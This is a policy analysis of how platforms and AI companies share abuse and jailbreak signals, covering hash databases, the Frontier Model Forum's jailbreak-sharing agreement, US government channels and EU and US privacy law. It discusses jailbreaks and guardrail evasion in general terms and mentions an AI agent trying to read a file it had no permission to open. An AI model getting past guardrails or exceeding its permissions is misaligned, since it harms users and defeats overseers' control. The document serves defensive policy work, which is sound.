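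### Lists with a central reviewer

GIFCT and Lantern rely on each company to judge what belongs in the pool, while the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, uses its own staff. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, trained assessors look at every image before its hash goes on the list, and a separate team checks their grading. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* reports that the charity added 317,101 images and videos this way in 2025. This costs more than letting members decide what to upload, but a small company without reviewers can have more confidence in the list.

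NCMEC's collection also helps with incompatible hash formats. Companies use different video hashing systems, and a hash from one can't be matched with a hash from another. A project with Meta, Google and the child-safety group Thorn makes these formats work with NCMEC's database, and had hashed more than 784,000 videos by the end of 2025. Prompt fingerprints from different embedding models can't be matched either. A central body could recompute them whenever the model changed if it kept the original prompts, but it would then hold a large store of customers' conversations.

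StopNCII lets adults who fear that someone will publish an intimate image of them hash it on their own phone or computer, and only the hash goes to participating platforms. This keeps the image private, but it also means that nobody can check it before its hash enters the list, so platforms have to review whatever matches.

### When a shared signal is wrong

A pool can spread one company's mistake to all the others. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry, summarises its discussion of this risk in *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025). The summary notes that wrongful enforcement is more likely to affect Muslims, LGBTQ people and speakers of minority languages. Small platforms are also less able to check what they receive.

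The usual reply is that every recipient must make its own decision. Suppose a company wrongly flags someone who also uses five other services in the pool. If reviewers at each service wrongly confirm 5% of such signals, the chance that the person loses at least one more account is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If the reviewers mostly trust the label and confirm half of the wrong signals, the chance is 97%. Review therefore helps a great deal, but only if the reviewers judge each signal independently of its label.

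There is little evidence on how carefully companies check. GIFCT lets members record whether they agree with a hash's label, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Nearly all of it was agreement, which could mean that errors are rare or that few people look for them. Business for Social Responsibility, the consultancy that the Tech Coalition commissioned to assess Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that laws could pressure companies to act on every signal they receive, and that some might respond by automating the decision.

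Reviewers also need the original content to check a hash. GIFCT's members may withdraw a hash once they have deleted that content, since privacy laws limit how long they can keep it. An AI pool with the same practice could lose many of its fingerprints within weeks as logs like OpenAI's expire.

Appeals only partly solve the problem. Both schemes require members to let users appeal, and Lantern's participants must withdraw signals that no longer apply. But only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. Someone who wins an appeal at one platform may still have a signal against them in the pool, and may not know which company put it there. Participants in the discussion wanted users to be able to contest the signals as well as the resulting bans.

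Participants removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, some because they had reached their time limit and others because they no longer met the rules. The Tech Coalition keeps only the type of signal and the date of removal, so it can't tell from these records how many were mistakes. An AI pool could avoid this problem by recording a reason for each deletion without keeping the deleted text.

The Tech Coalition tightened its rules in 2025 for signals about children who appear to have abused others. Companies must take extra care to verify these signals and share them only with the platform directly involved, so a mistaken signal reaches one company instead of thirty.

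### How definitions widen

GIFCT's founders began with the United Nations sanctions list because they could all agree on it. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that, as a result, nearly all the hashes related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and similar groups. Manifestos by white supremacist attackers didn't qualify, even when they had inspired further violence. An article from GNET (2021), the academic network that GIFCT funds, argued that the list probably failed three reasonable tests, those of being unbiased, global and updated in real time.

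GIFCT responded by adding the content-based criteria, which made its database less one-sided. By the end of 2024, about 91% of hashes had a content-based label. Of those labels, 76% were for glorifying terrorist acts and only 2% for imminent, credible threats. These criteria are vaguer than the sanctions list, which anyone can check. Deciding what glorifies terrorism takes judgement, and the same footage may appear in both propaganda and a news report.

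Lantern's definitions have widened too. Its tags cover some material that breaks platforms' rules but isn't illegal, and in 2025 it added a tag for sadistic online exploitation. The Tech Coalition's main safeguard is to limit the programme to child sexual exploitation, so participants can't use it to report fraud or political extremism that doesn't involve such exploitation. An AI pool would need a similar limit, and "harmful prompts" would be far too broad because AI companies disagree about what that includes.

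### Outside checks and government pressure

Researchers can't inspect either database freely. The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, complained in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* that outsiders learned little about how members used the database. BSR recommended an advisory board for Lantern and suggested looking into independent audits and access for trusted researchers.

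BSR also explained why companies might resist disclosure. Abusers could use published details to evade detection, participants could face legal trouble, and governments could learn what data to demand. It suggested sharing more information with a chosen group than with the public. Child abuse material is especially difficult to audit because an auditor can't simply ask for a sample of the files.

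GIFCT has become somewhat more open. In 2024 it had researchers from START, a US terrorism research centre, lead a review of the database with members and outside experts. It later added two elected companies, Discord and Twitch, to a board that had consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. The Tech Coalition publishes yearly figures and had BSR review Lantern's AI-related signals and its expansion to banks. These reviews cover the rules and the risks, but readers can't tell from the yearly totals whether a particular signal belongs in the pool.

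Governments might also try to add names to Lantern or get information from it. According to BSR, Lantern's participants promise not to accept signals directly from governments and to disclose any government request within 14 days. Three companies reported requests in 2024. The Tech Coalition followed up with them but hasn't published who made the requests or what the requesters received.

One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion replied to these criticisms by arguing that refusing to share would probably harm human rights more than sharing does, especially where children are at risk. This argument is strong for a confirmed abuse video but much weaker for a prompt that might be a jailbreak or a student's question, because the harm prevented is less certain and the person affected is more likely to be innocent.

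### AI companies in the coalitions

Several AI companies have joined these coalitions. Anthropic became a GIFCT member in 2025, although GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) doesn't say whether Anthropic adds hashes or checks its users' uploads against them. OpenAI has a seat on the Tech Coalition's board, and the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists it among Lantern's 35 participants. Nvidia and Stability AI, which makes image generators, are also members of the Tech Coalition.

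The coalitions' clearest published contribution is to reporting. A Tech Coalition group that included leading AI companies wrote a template for reporting AI-generated abuse material to NCMEC, with fields for the prompt, the output and any sign that the result had spread to other platforms. The companies that build models wrote a separate template for material that their own safety testers produce by accident, so that investigators don't waste time looking for a suspect. A pool of guardrail trigger data would need the same distinction, since testers set off guardrails too.

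Lantern shows fewer signs of involvement by AI companies so far. Participants shared 5,641 signals tagged as AI-related content in 2025, up from 327 the year before. All of them were web addresses shared by social media companies, and most led to apps that create fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned to start a group in 2026 for participants that offer AI services.

Lantern already accepts prompts, which it counts in the same category as keywords. That category grew nearly ninetyfold to 32,729 signals in 2025. The Tech Coalition doesn't say how many of these were prompts, whether an AI company supplied any, or how many led to a ban. That information would be the closest thing to a public test of prompt sharing between companies.

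### Why a prompt is harder to share than a video

A known abuse video is illegal almost everywhere, whoever uploads it. The legal status of terrorist material is less clear, and Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* notes that other kinds of harmful content have benefited from decades of settled law and investment. Most suspicious prompts are harder still to judge, because even asking how a toxin works is usually legal.

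Files also stay the same long enough for reviewers to examine them and other companies to find copies, whereas attackers keep rewording their jailbreaks. The usernames in Lantern's trial were useful because they identified confirmed offenders on a particular service, which a prompt can't do.

Requests for child abuse material are therefore the easiest place for AI companies to start. Such requests are almost never innocent, the companies already report these cases to NCMEC, and Lantern has rules for checking and deleting signals. Success there would be weak evidence that companies could share prompts about hacking or biology, where a reviewer often needs to know who is asking.

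For new jailbreaks, GIFCT's incident procedure may be a better model than its database. AI companies could open a temporary channel when one of them confirms a dangerous technique, exchange examples, and close it once they have all tested their guardrails. This would involve far less customer data than a permanent pool. But GIFCT usually learns of an attack from public events, whereas a jailbreak can spread for weeks before anyone knows to declare an incident.

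## What AI companies share with one another and with governments

Since March 2025, the AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have had an agreement that lets them privately share details of new jailbreak techniques with one another. Several US government bodies also want to hear about threats involving AI, and more exchanges are planned. Most of these channels are new, and there is little public information about what is shared through them.

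### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the FMF in 2023, and Amazon and Meta are also members. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the organisation worked for about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle what they could share. Sharing is voluntary, only members can take part, and the information must fall into one of three categories:

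| Category | The FMF's examples | Guardrail data that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | A prompt that got past a guardrail |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical indicators | Addresses of accounts that keep probing a guardrail |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act by itself | Little or none |

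The agreement is meant for serious risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The FMF defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A propaganda operation or an ordinary scam would therefore probably fall outside the agreement, unless the people behind it had also used a jailbreak or broken into accounts. Propaganda and scams make up much of the misuse described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports.

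Before the agreement, the FMF notified researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its threat reports. The agreement also covers material that would be dangerous to publish.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Guardrails make many of their mistakes on such prompts. If every member ran the same test prompts through its own guardrail, members could learn how their definitions of harm differ without exchanging customer text.

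A repository of jailbreaks could provide much of what a pool offers against known techniques, since Peng and colleagues found that a guardrail can adapt to a new strategy from a single example. It would be much less useful for finding campaigns, because prompts alone don't show that the same group of accounts has moved from one provider to another, or that a certain kind of trigger is becoming more common everywhere at once.

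Frontier Model Forum members may use shared information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving misuse detection, profiling attackers, and creating synthetic training data to close known gaps in a model's safety. The list doesn't expressly mention banning a person another member has named.

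The FMF also writes that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no examples. It hasn't published how many jailbreaks members exchanged, how long warnings take to arrive, or how many attacks companies found only because of a warning. It also hasn't disclosed whether any company's guardrails automatically send records to another's. A "repository" sounds like something people compiled by hand, though it could also include prompts copied directly from guardrail logs.

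Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement gives members earlier warning. Sharing would count as successful whether a member sent a thousand old jailbreaks in one batch or a single new one within an hour. Lantern's operators publish yearly totals for signals and bans, so the FMF could presumably publish similar figures without revealing any prompts.

### Sharing signs of distillation

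Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect illicit distillation. The FMF's May 2026 brief, published five weeks later, doesn't mention distillation.

Distillation gives rival AI companies an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because each loses money and a technical lead if a competitor copies its model. The same reseller may also target several companies. Anthropic has described one that offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. When one company bans such a reseller's accounts, the others could use the addresses and payment details behind them to look for the reseller on their own services.

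The arrangement for reporting distillation is weaker evidence that companies would pool guardrail triggers. A lab that distils a model may send it millions of ordinary questions about mathematics or programming, which no safety guardrail would flag. Companies can detect this traffic by its volume and by similarities between accounts, so they may not need to exchange prompts. Reporting that it was the victim of distillation is also less embarrassing for a company than reporting a successful jailbreak, because the company then has to admit that its own safeguards failed.

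### Channels to the US government

In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released a playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and foreign governments. The playbook describes how partners can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, which protections apply, and what CISA does with a report. Its procedures are for people to follow, and it doesn't create a feed that guardrails could connect to.

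President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more permanent arrangement, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals, banks and power companies.

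The AI-ISAC was still in development in February 2026. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said officials were considering several options in a draft memo and had no timetable. He didn't want to duplicate what companies had already built, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, has argued that the government would do better to use the organisations it already has.

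Whether AI needs its own centre depends partly on how much AI-related attacks differ from those that existing centres handle. In CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said that phishing may remain the same kind of attack when criminals use AI to do it. If so, an existing ISAC could circulate the malicious domains as usual. It would be less suited to sharing jailbreaks, because AI providers are the companies that can fix them and most of its members could do little with the prompts.

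Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026, focuses on flaws in ordinary software. Trump had ordered it six weeks earlier because AI models can now find such flaws much faster than people can fix them. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Department of War. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to scan its software and finds a flaw in an open-source component. The bank can report the flaw to Gold Eagle, which combines the report with others, removes duplicates and decides which flaws are most urgent. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm alert, says that Gold Eagle then sends selected reports to VINCE, an online system that CERT/CC has run since 2020. CERT/CC's coordinators can use VINCE to work with the component's maintainers on a repair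 before the flaw becomes public.

The public descriptions of Gold Eagle don't mention jailbreaks or guardrail triggers. Its process would need changes to handle them, because one jailbreak may affect five companies' models to different degrees and each company has to fix its own. AI flaws can be reported to the same coordinators through the FLARE-AI reporting tool.

Gold Eagle's host, CERT/CC, is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a research centre that the Department of War sponsors. US rules require such centres to avoid conflicts of interest and generally bar them from competing with private companies. A pool of AI companies could therefore plausibly use one to host the trusted analyst who reads prompts from every member. But K&L Gates also points out that these centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. Companies would want to know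 whether the sponsor could then see their customers' conversations.

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, but said the initiative could help organisations decide what to repair first. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Anthropic was expected to take part and had promised officials advance access to its threat intelligence. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

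The ANCHOR-CI councils are a forum for discussion. The Department of Homeland Security announced them on 30 June 2026 to replace CIPAC, which the administration had abolished in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive describes four kinds of council: those for single sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for industries that span several sectors, and for regions. CISA manages the councils and approves their members. The department set them up for two years and can renew them.

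AI companies might fit best in an industry council, because AI is not an official critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommends making it one, with CISA as the lead agency. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, the councils are exempt from the transparency law that covers most federal advisory committees, so members could discuss a jailbreak in private. Meetings would still be far too slow for sharing individual prompts.

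In October 2026, Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). By mid-October, it had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). CISA has had no visible role in the task force, and experts said its absence could make work with infrastructure operators harder (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA's absence could also leave AI companies unsure whom to call, since the agency manages ANCHOR-CI and wrote the playbook.

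The task force is also discussing national standards for AI developers, which would cover how they report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members discussed possible approaches at a meeting on 12 November but adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. A separate White House accord, which six AI companies signed in September, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

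### Reporting in Europe and Britain

The EU relies more on legal duties. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The FMF distinguishes such incident reporting from information sharing. A company reports to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and usually starts before anything has gone badly wrong.

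Guardrail triggers are mostly suited to voluntary sharing rather than mandatory reporting, since a blocked request is rarely a serious incident. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that voluntary channels are also better for near misses and false positives, because a broad duty to report them would make serious cases harder to find. In Britain, the AI Security Institute finds some jailbreaks by testing companies' safeguards itself. These tests reveal weaknesses but don't show which ones attackers are using.

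### Two proposals for wider exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would include far more companies than the FMF. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, proposed it in August 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and no single company would control the findings. SAFE would notify affected organisations, study what failed, and possibly publish tests and detection rules for anyone to use.

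For AI agents, a guardrail trigger can also be a near miss. If an agent at one company tries to open a file it has no permission to read and a guardrail stops it, no harm is done, so the company would normally keep the record to itself. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that such near misses would be the most valuable part of SAFE, because other companies run similar agents and would otherwise never hear about the attempt.

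SAFE mainly addresses agents' failures, and a person trying out jailbreaks is a different problem. An agent's developer wants the failure understood and has no reason to disguise it, whereas an attacker will change methods after reading a published detection rule. SAFE could handle both if it shared the details of jailbreaks with fewer people.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and AI companies would combine what they know. Companies see what people ask their models, while intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to build a weapon and what they still lack. Hersman points out that much of the government's knowledge is highly classified. An analyst at an AI company could therefore dismiss a flagged question about an obscure piece of laboratory equipment that a government specialist would recognise at once.

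Hersman considers the gap widest in biology. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so companies and officials have practice exchanging warnings about them. Biological attacks are very rare, and no comparable channel exists for warnings about them. The planned chikungunya experiments that Anthropic uncovered support this argument, because the institution behind the request mattered as much as its content.

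Companies would have to trust the government with more than a list of web domains. A fusion centre would be most useful if it could compare real users' prompts with secret intelligence, but those users could not find out about a mistaken match or contest it. Several think tanks have proposed similar channels, and Hersman's essay cites three of them.

| Channel | Who takes part | Data | Speed | Legal protection | Status |
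|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Six AI companies | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Not published | Terms agreed among members | Active since March 2025 |
| Distillation sharing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signs of illicit distillation | Not published | Probably the FMF's terms | Reported in April 2026 |
| CISA playbook | CISA's partners | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Case by case | Existing law | Published in January 2025 |
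| AI-ISAC | AI companies, infrastructure operators, government | Threats to AI security | Not decided | Not decided | In development in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Agencies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, open-source projects | Software flaws found with AI | Urgent flaws first | Depends on how a company submits | Active since July 2026 |
| ANCHOR-CI | Infrastructure operators, government | Discussion of threats | Meetings | Private meetings, no liability protection | Set up in July 2026 |
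| SAFE | Open to the wider industry | Incidents and near misses | "Timely" notice to those affected | Confidential reports, existing duties still apply | Draft of August 2026 |
| Fusion centre | Government, leading AI companies | Threat information, some of it classified | Not yet running | None yet | Proposed in July 2026 |

The FMF agreement is the only one of these channels that is known to be carrying jailbreaks between providers.

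### Why a company might keep a jailbreak to itself

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest example of how a jailbreak report can harm a company. Anthropic also had to take down Mythos 5, the more powerful model on which Fable is based. Hersman notes that Anthropic disputed the decision and called the jailbreak narrow. The company restored access only after reaching an agreement with the government.

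Other companies may conclude that even a minor jailbreak can take their main product off the market for weeks, which could affect what they share. Suppose a company tells others about 50 jailbreaks of its own model each year, and each report has a 1% chance of reaching a regulator who suspends the model. The company would then face an average of one suspension every two years.

chance of at least one suspension = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

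If the company shared only ten, the chance would fall to about 10%. It would probably hold back the most serious jailbreaks, which other providers most need to know about, because those are the most likely to alarm a regulator.

The June case doesn't prove that companies have begun to withhold jailbreaks, and outsiders couldn't easily tell if they had. The evidence from other industries is better. After the administration abolished CIPAC, several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government. CIPAC had protected companies from legal consequences for what they said in its meetings. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes that protection as the feature industry valued most, and ANCHOR-CI doesn't offer it.

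Gold Eagle has a similar problem. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer says that a bank that reports vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents about safety incidents. An agency could also request any warning that an AI company sent to a competitor, and that warning may describe in detail how a safeguard failed.

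The FMF wants governments to keep information sharing separate from enforcement, arguing that companies will share less if joining an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The task force has discussed letting infrastructure operators disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page from the software vendor Emergent, goes further, saying the task force is urging agencies to limit liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. That would be a significant change, but the Reuters account mentions no new protection.

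Full immunity for reported failures would let a careless company escape punishment by reporting them. A narrower rule could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them investigate the same failure by other means. Companies would still face the consequences of poor safeguards, but warning others wouldn't make those consequences worse.

### Researchers who find a jailbreak that works everywhere

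Outside researchers find many jailbreaks but can't submit them directly to the FMF's exchange, because only member companies take part. Someone who finds a technique that works on five companies' models normally has to contact each company separately. Each may have its own form, definition of a valid report and rules about what the researcher may tell others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would let the researcher contact one organization instead of five.

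The researcher also has to decide when to publish. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of fixing the problem within 30 days, independently of the others.

chance that all five have fixed it = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Publishing after 30 days would therefore usually leave at least one company exposed, but waiting for the slowest company could keep the public and smaller developers uninformed for months. A coordinator could at least find out which companies still need time and press any that don't answer.

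VINCE, CERT/CC's vulnerability coordination platform, already lets researchers submit reports, in some cases anonymously, and lets coordinators and several companies discuss a problem in one place. But CERT/CC developed its methods for software flaws, where everyone can usually agree on whether a repair works. With a jailbreak, a company may block the reported prompts and still be vulnerable to a reworded version, so the researcher and the company could reasonably disagree about whether the problem is fixed.

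Researchers also have limited legal protection. The US Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The law firm K&L Gates points out that any administration can change this policy. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing or affect state laws. A researcher who tests one jailbreak on five services therefore has to worry about five companies' terms.

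### Developers outside the FMF

SpaceXAI was not one of the FMF's six members in May 2026. The FMF plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of leading models, so smaller developers will probably wait longer.

A small company doesn't always need direct access. If it builds a chatbot on a member's model and uses that member's guardrails, it benefits when the member updates them after a warning. A company that runs its own model doesn't get those updates, and may have only a few people to look for new jailbreaks. The FMF could give such companies an updated guardrail without giving them the working jailbreak prompts.

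Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't see what people type into copies on other machines, so they have few guardrail triggers to contribute. They also can't recall a model after a serious jailbreak, and users can remove its guardrails. A shared warning would therefore mainly help these developers train their next version.

Cloud companies that host open-weight models for customers are in a better position to take part. They can run a guardrail around the model, record when it triggers, and update it within days. SAFE's draft rules apply to both open and proprietary systems, so SAFE could give these hosts a place to share what they find. An exchange limited to FMF members would miss attackers who use non-member hosts. If attackers moved to one of those hosts, members might see only that some of their most persistent accounts had become inactive.

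## Privacy law and promises to customers

A jailbreak written by a company's own testers contains nothing private, but a record from a live guardrail often does. Suppose a nurse in Lyon asks a chatbot which common painkillers are dangerous for someone taking her HIV medication. A guardrail mistakes this for a question about poisoning and flags it. The provider could send other AI companies any of four versions of the record:

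- the full record, with her prompt, account number and internet address
- the prompt with her name, employer and city removed
- a fingerprint of the prompt
- the week's count of similar triggers, which her question raised from 411 to 412

Whether the provider may send each version depends on where she lives, who receives it and what the provider has promised its customers.

### When a recipient holds personal data

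The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The full record qualifies. If the provider replaces the nurse's account details with a code and keeps the key separately, the record becomes pseudonymised, but it is still personal data for the provider because it holds the key.

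The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, and several people complained that they hadn't been told. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data might not be personal data for a recipient that can't identify the people concerned. But the duty to tell people about recipients of their data applies when an organisation collects it, so the board had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

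The case concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), a company that pseudonymises data and passes it on remains bound by data protection law. An AI provider that turned prompts into fingerprints would therefore still have its own duties. Its privacy notice would have to tell users that other companies receive information derived from flagged prompts.

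The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took up the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Under the draft, a person is identifiable if someone could distinguish them from others and treat them differently by means reasonably likely to be used, even without knowing their name. In one example, an advertising company receives only codes computed from website visitors' devices. The codes are personal data for that company because it uses them to follow people from site to site. The same reasoning would apply to a stable user code that AI providers shared to recognise someone one of them had banned.

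It is less clear whether a prompt fingerprint is personal data, because it represents a text rather than a user. But if the nurse asked a second chatbot the same question, its provider could match the fingerprint to her account there, and finding such matches is the purpose of the exchange. Members can also guess at a prompt and check the guess against the fingerprint. A member that couldn't recover the text might hire someone who could, and the EDPB counts that as a means of identification. A contract forbidding members to identify anyone would help, but the EDPB says contracts should only supplement technical protection. A pool would be wise to assume that fingerprints are personal data for every member. An outside organisation that ran the pool on the members' instructions would have to assume the same, because the EDPB would assess whether the data is personal from the perspective of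 the members, who hold the original prompts.

Removing names from prompts may not make them anonymous either. The EDPB's first test is whether the data contain a unique combination of details relating to one person, and a few sentences of free text usually do. The provider then has to examine whether someone could single that person out. Even one failed redaction can affect a whole file. If redaction works for 99.9% of 100,000 prompts, 100 people remain identifiable, and the provider must treat the entire file as personal data unless it handles those prompts separately.

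The weekly count is the easiest to share. The EDPB suggests deciding whether a statistic reveals something about one person by comparing the results with and without that person's record. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. Nobody could learn much about the nurse from a national total of 412, especially with some noise added. But if the count from her own hospital's chatbot were one, colleagues might guess who had asked.

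Regulators may be more flexible in practice than this guidance suggests. In May 2026 the EDPB commented on a plan to give Google's competitors anonymised search data, which resembles a pool of redacted prompts. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the board called the click data highly unique but accepted anonymisation that relied partly on contracts. However, Google is legally obliged to share search data, whereas AI companies would pool prompts by choice.

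The rules could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement, the board and the privacy supervisor for EU institutions strongly urged lawmakers to reject that definition. National governments decided in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Its members have proposed many changes, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments for its *Ranking* (2026). The EDPB's guidance is also a draft, and the board took comments on it until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*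 (2026).

### Grounds for sharing under EU law

A provider needs a legal basis to share personal data. The most likely one is legitimate interests, which requires that the provider has a genuine interest, that the sharing is necessary to serve it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Recital 49 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest. Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping malicious code. Stopping a prompt injection that makes an agent steal e-mails fits these examples well. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a poison doesn't threaten any network, so a provider would have to rely on a broader interest in preventing misuse of its product.

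That broader interest has some support. In its report on a public consultation, the EDPB notes that respondents welcomed the view in its draft guidelines that online platforms may rely on legitimate interests when they voluntarily look for illegal content (EDPB, 2026). The board adopted the final version in September 2026. But the guidelines concern a platform's investigations of its own service, and most suspicious prompts aren't illegal.

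Recital 49 also limits security processing to what is strictly necessary and proportionate. If noisy counts would reveal a campaign, a provider would find it hard to justify sending everyone the prompts. This favours exchanging counts first and fingerprints only when needed.

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the two purposes are related, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use could affect the person. Users might expect a provider to check their prompts for abuse, but they probably don't expect a competitor to train a guardrail on them. A rule that members may use shared data only for security would help, particularly if it prevented them from using prompts to improve their products.

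The nurse's prompt raises a more serious problem because it reveals information about her health. The GDPR treats health data as a special category, along with data on religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects. To process such data, a company needs a further justification from a list in the GDPR, and legitimate interests isn't on that list. The nurse hasn't given explicit consent or made her illness public, either of which could have justified the processing. A law could authorise the sharing for reasons of substantial public interest, but a company can't give itself that authority through its terms of service.

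A provider also can't easily dismiss her prompt as one exception in a large batch. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling under which a mixed dataset counts as special-category data if its parts can't be processed separately. GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping* describes some possible leeway for companies that collect sensitive data incidentally, but the EDPB says there is no general exemption and each case needs its own assessment. That guidance is about copying public websites, whereas people tell chatbots about their illnesses directly, so a provider can expect to receive such data. The rule on special categories looks like a bigger obstacle to pooling prompts from Europe than the dispute over pseudonymised data.

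Sending personal data outside the EU requires another legal step, which sharing only truly anonymous totals would avoid. The sender can use standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission, or rely on a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. One such decision covers American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. A pool with members in several countries would have to check each destination, and a member would have to check again before forwarding the data.

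### US law on the contents of chats

The main federal law on disclosing stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It distinguishes the contents of a communication from other records about a customer, and companies from government agencies:

| What the provider discloses | To another company | To a government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Contents, such as a prompt | Prohibited without an exception | Prohibited without an exception or a legal order |
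| Other records, such as an internet address | Allowed | Prohibited without an exception or a legal order |

If the Act applied to the nurse's chatbot, the provider could give a competitor her internet address but not her prompt. It couldn't voluntarily give either to the police unless an exception applied.

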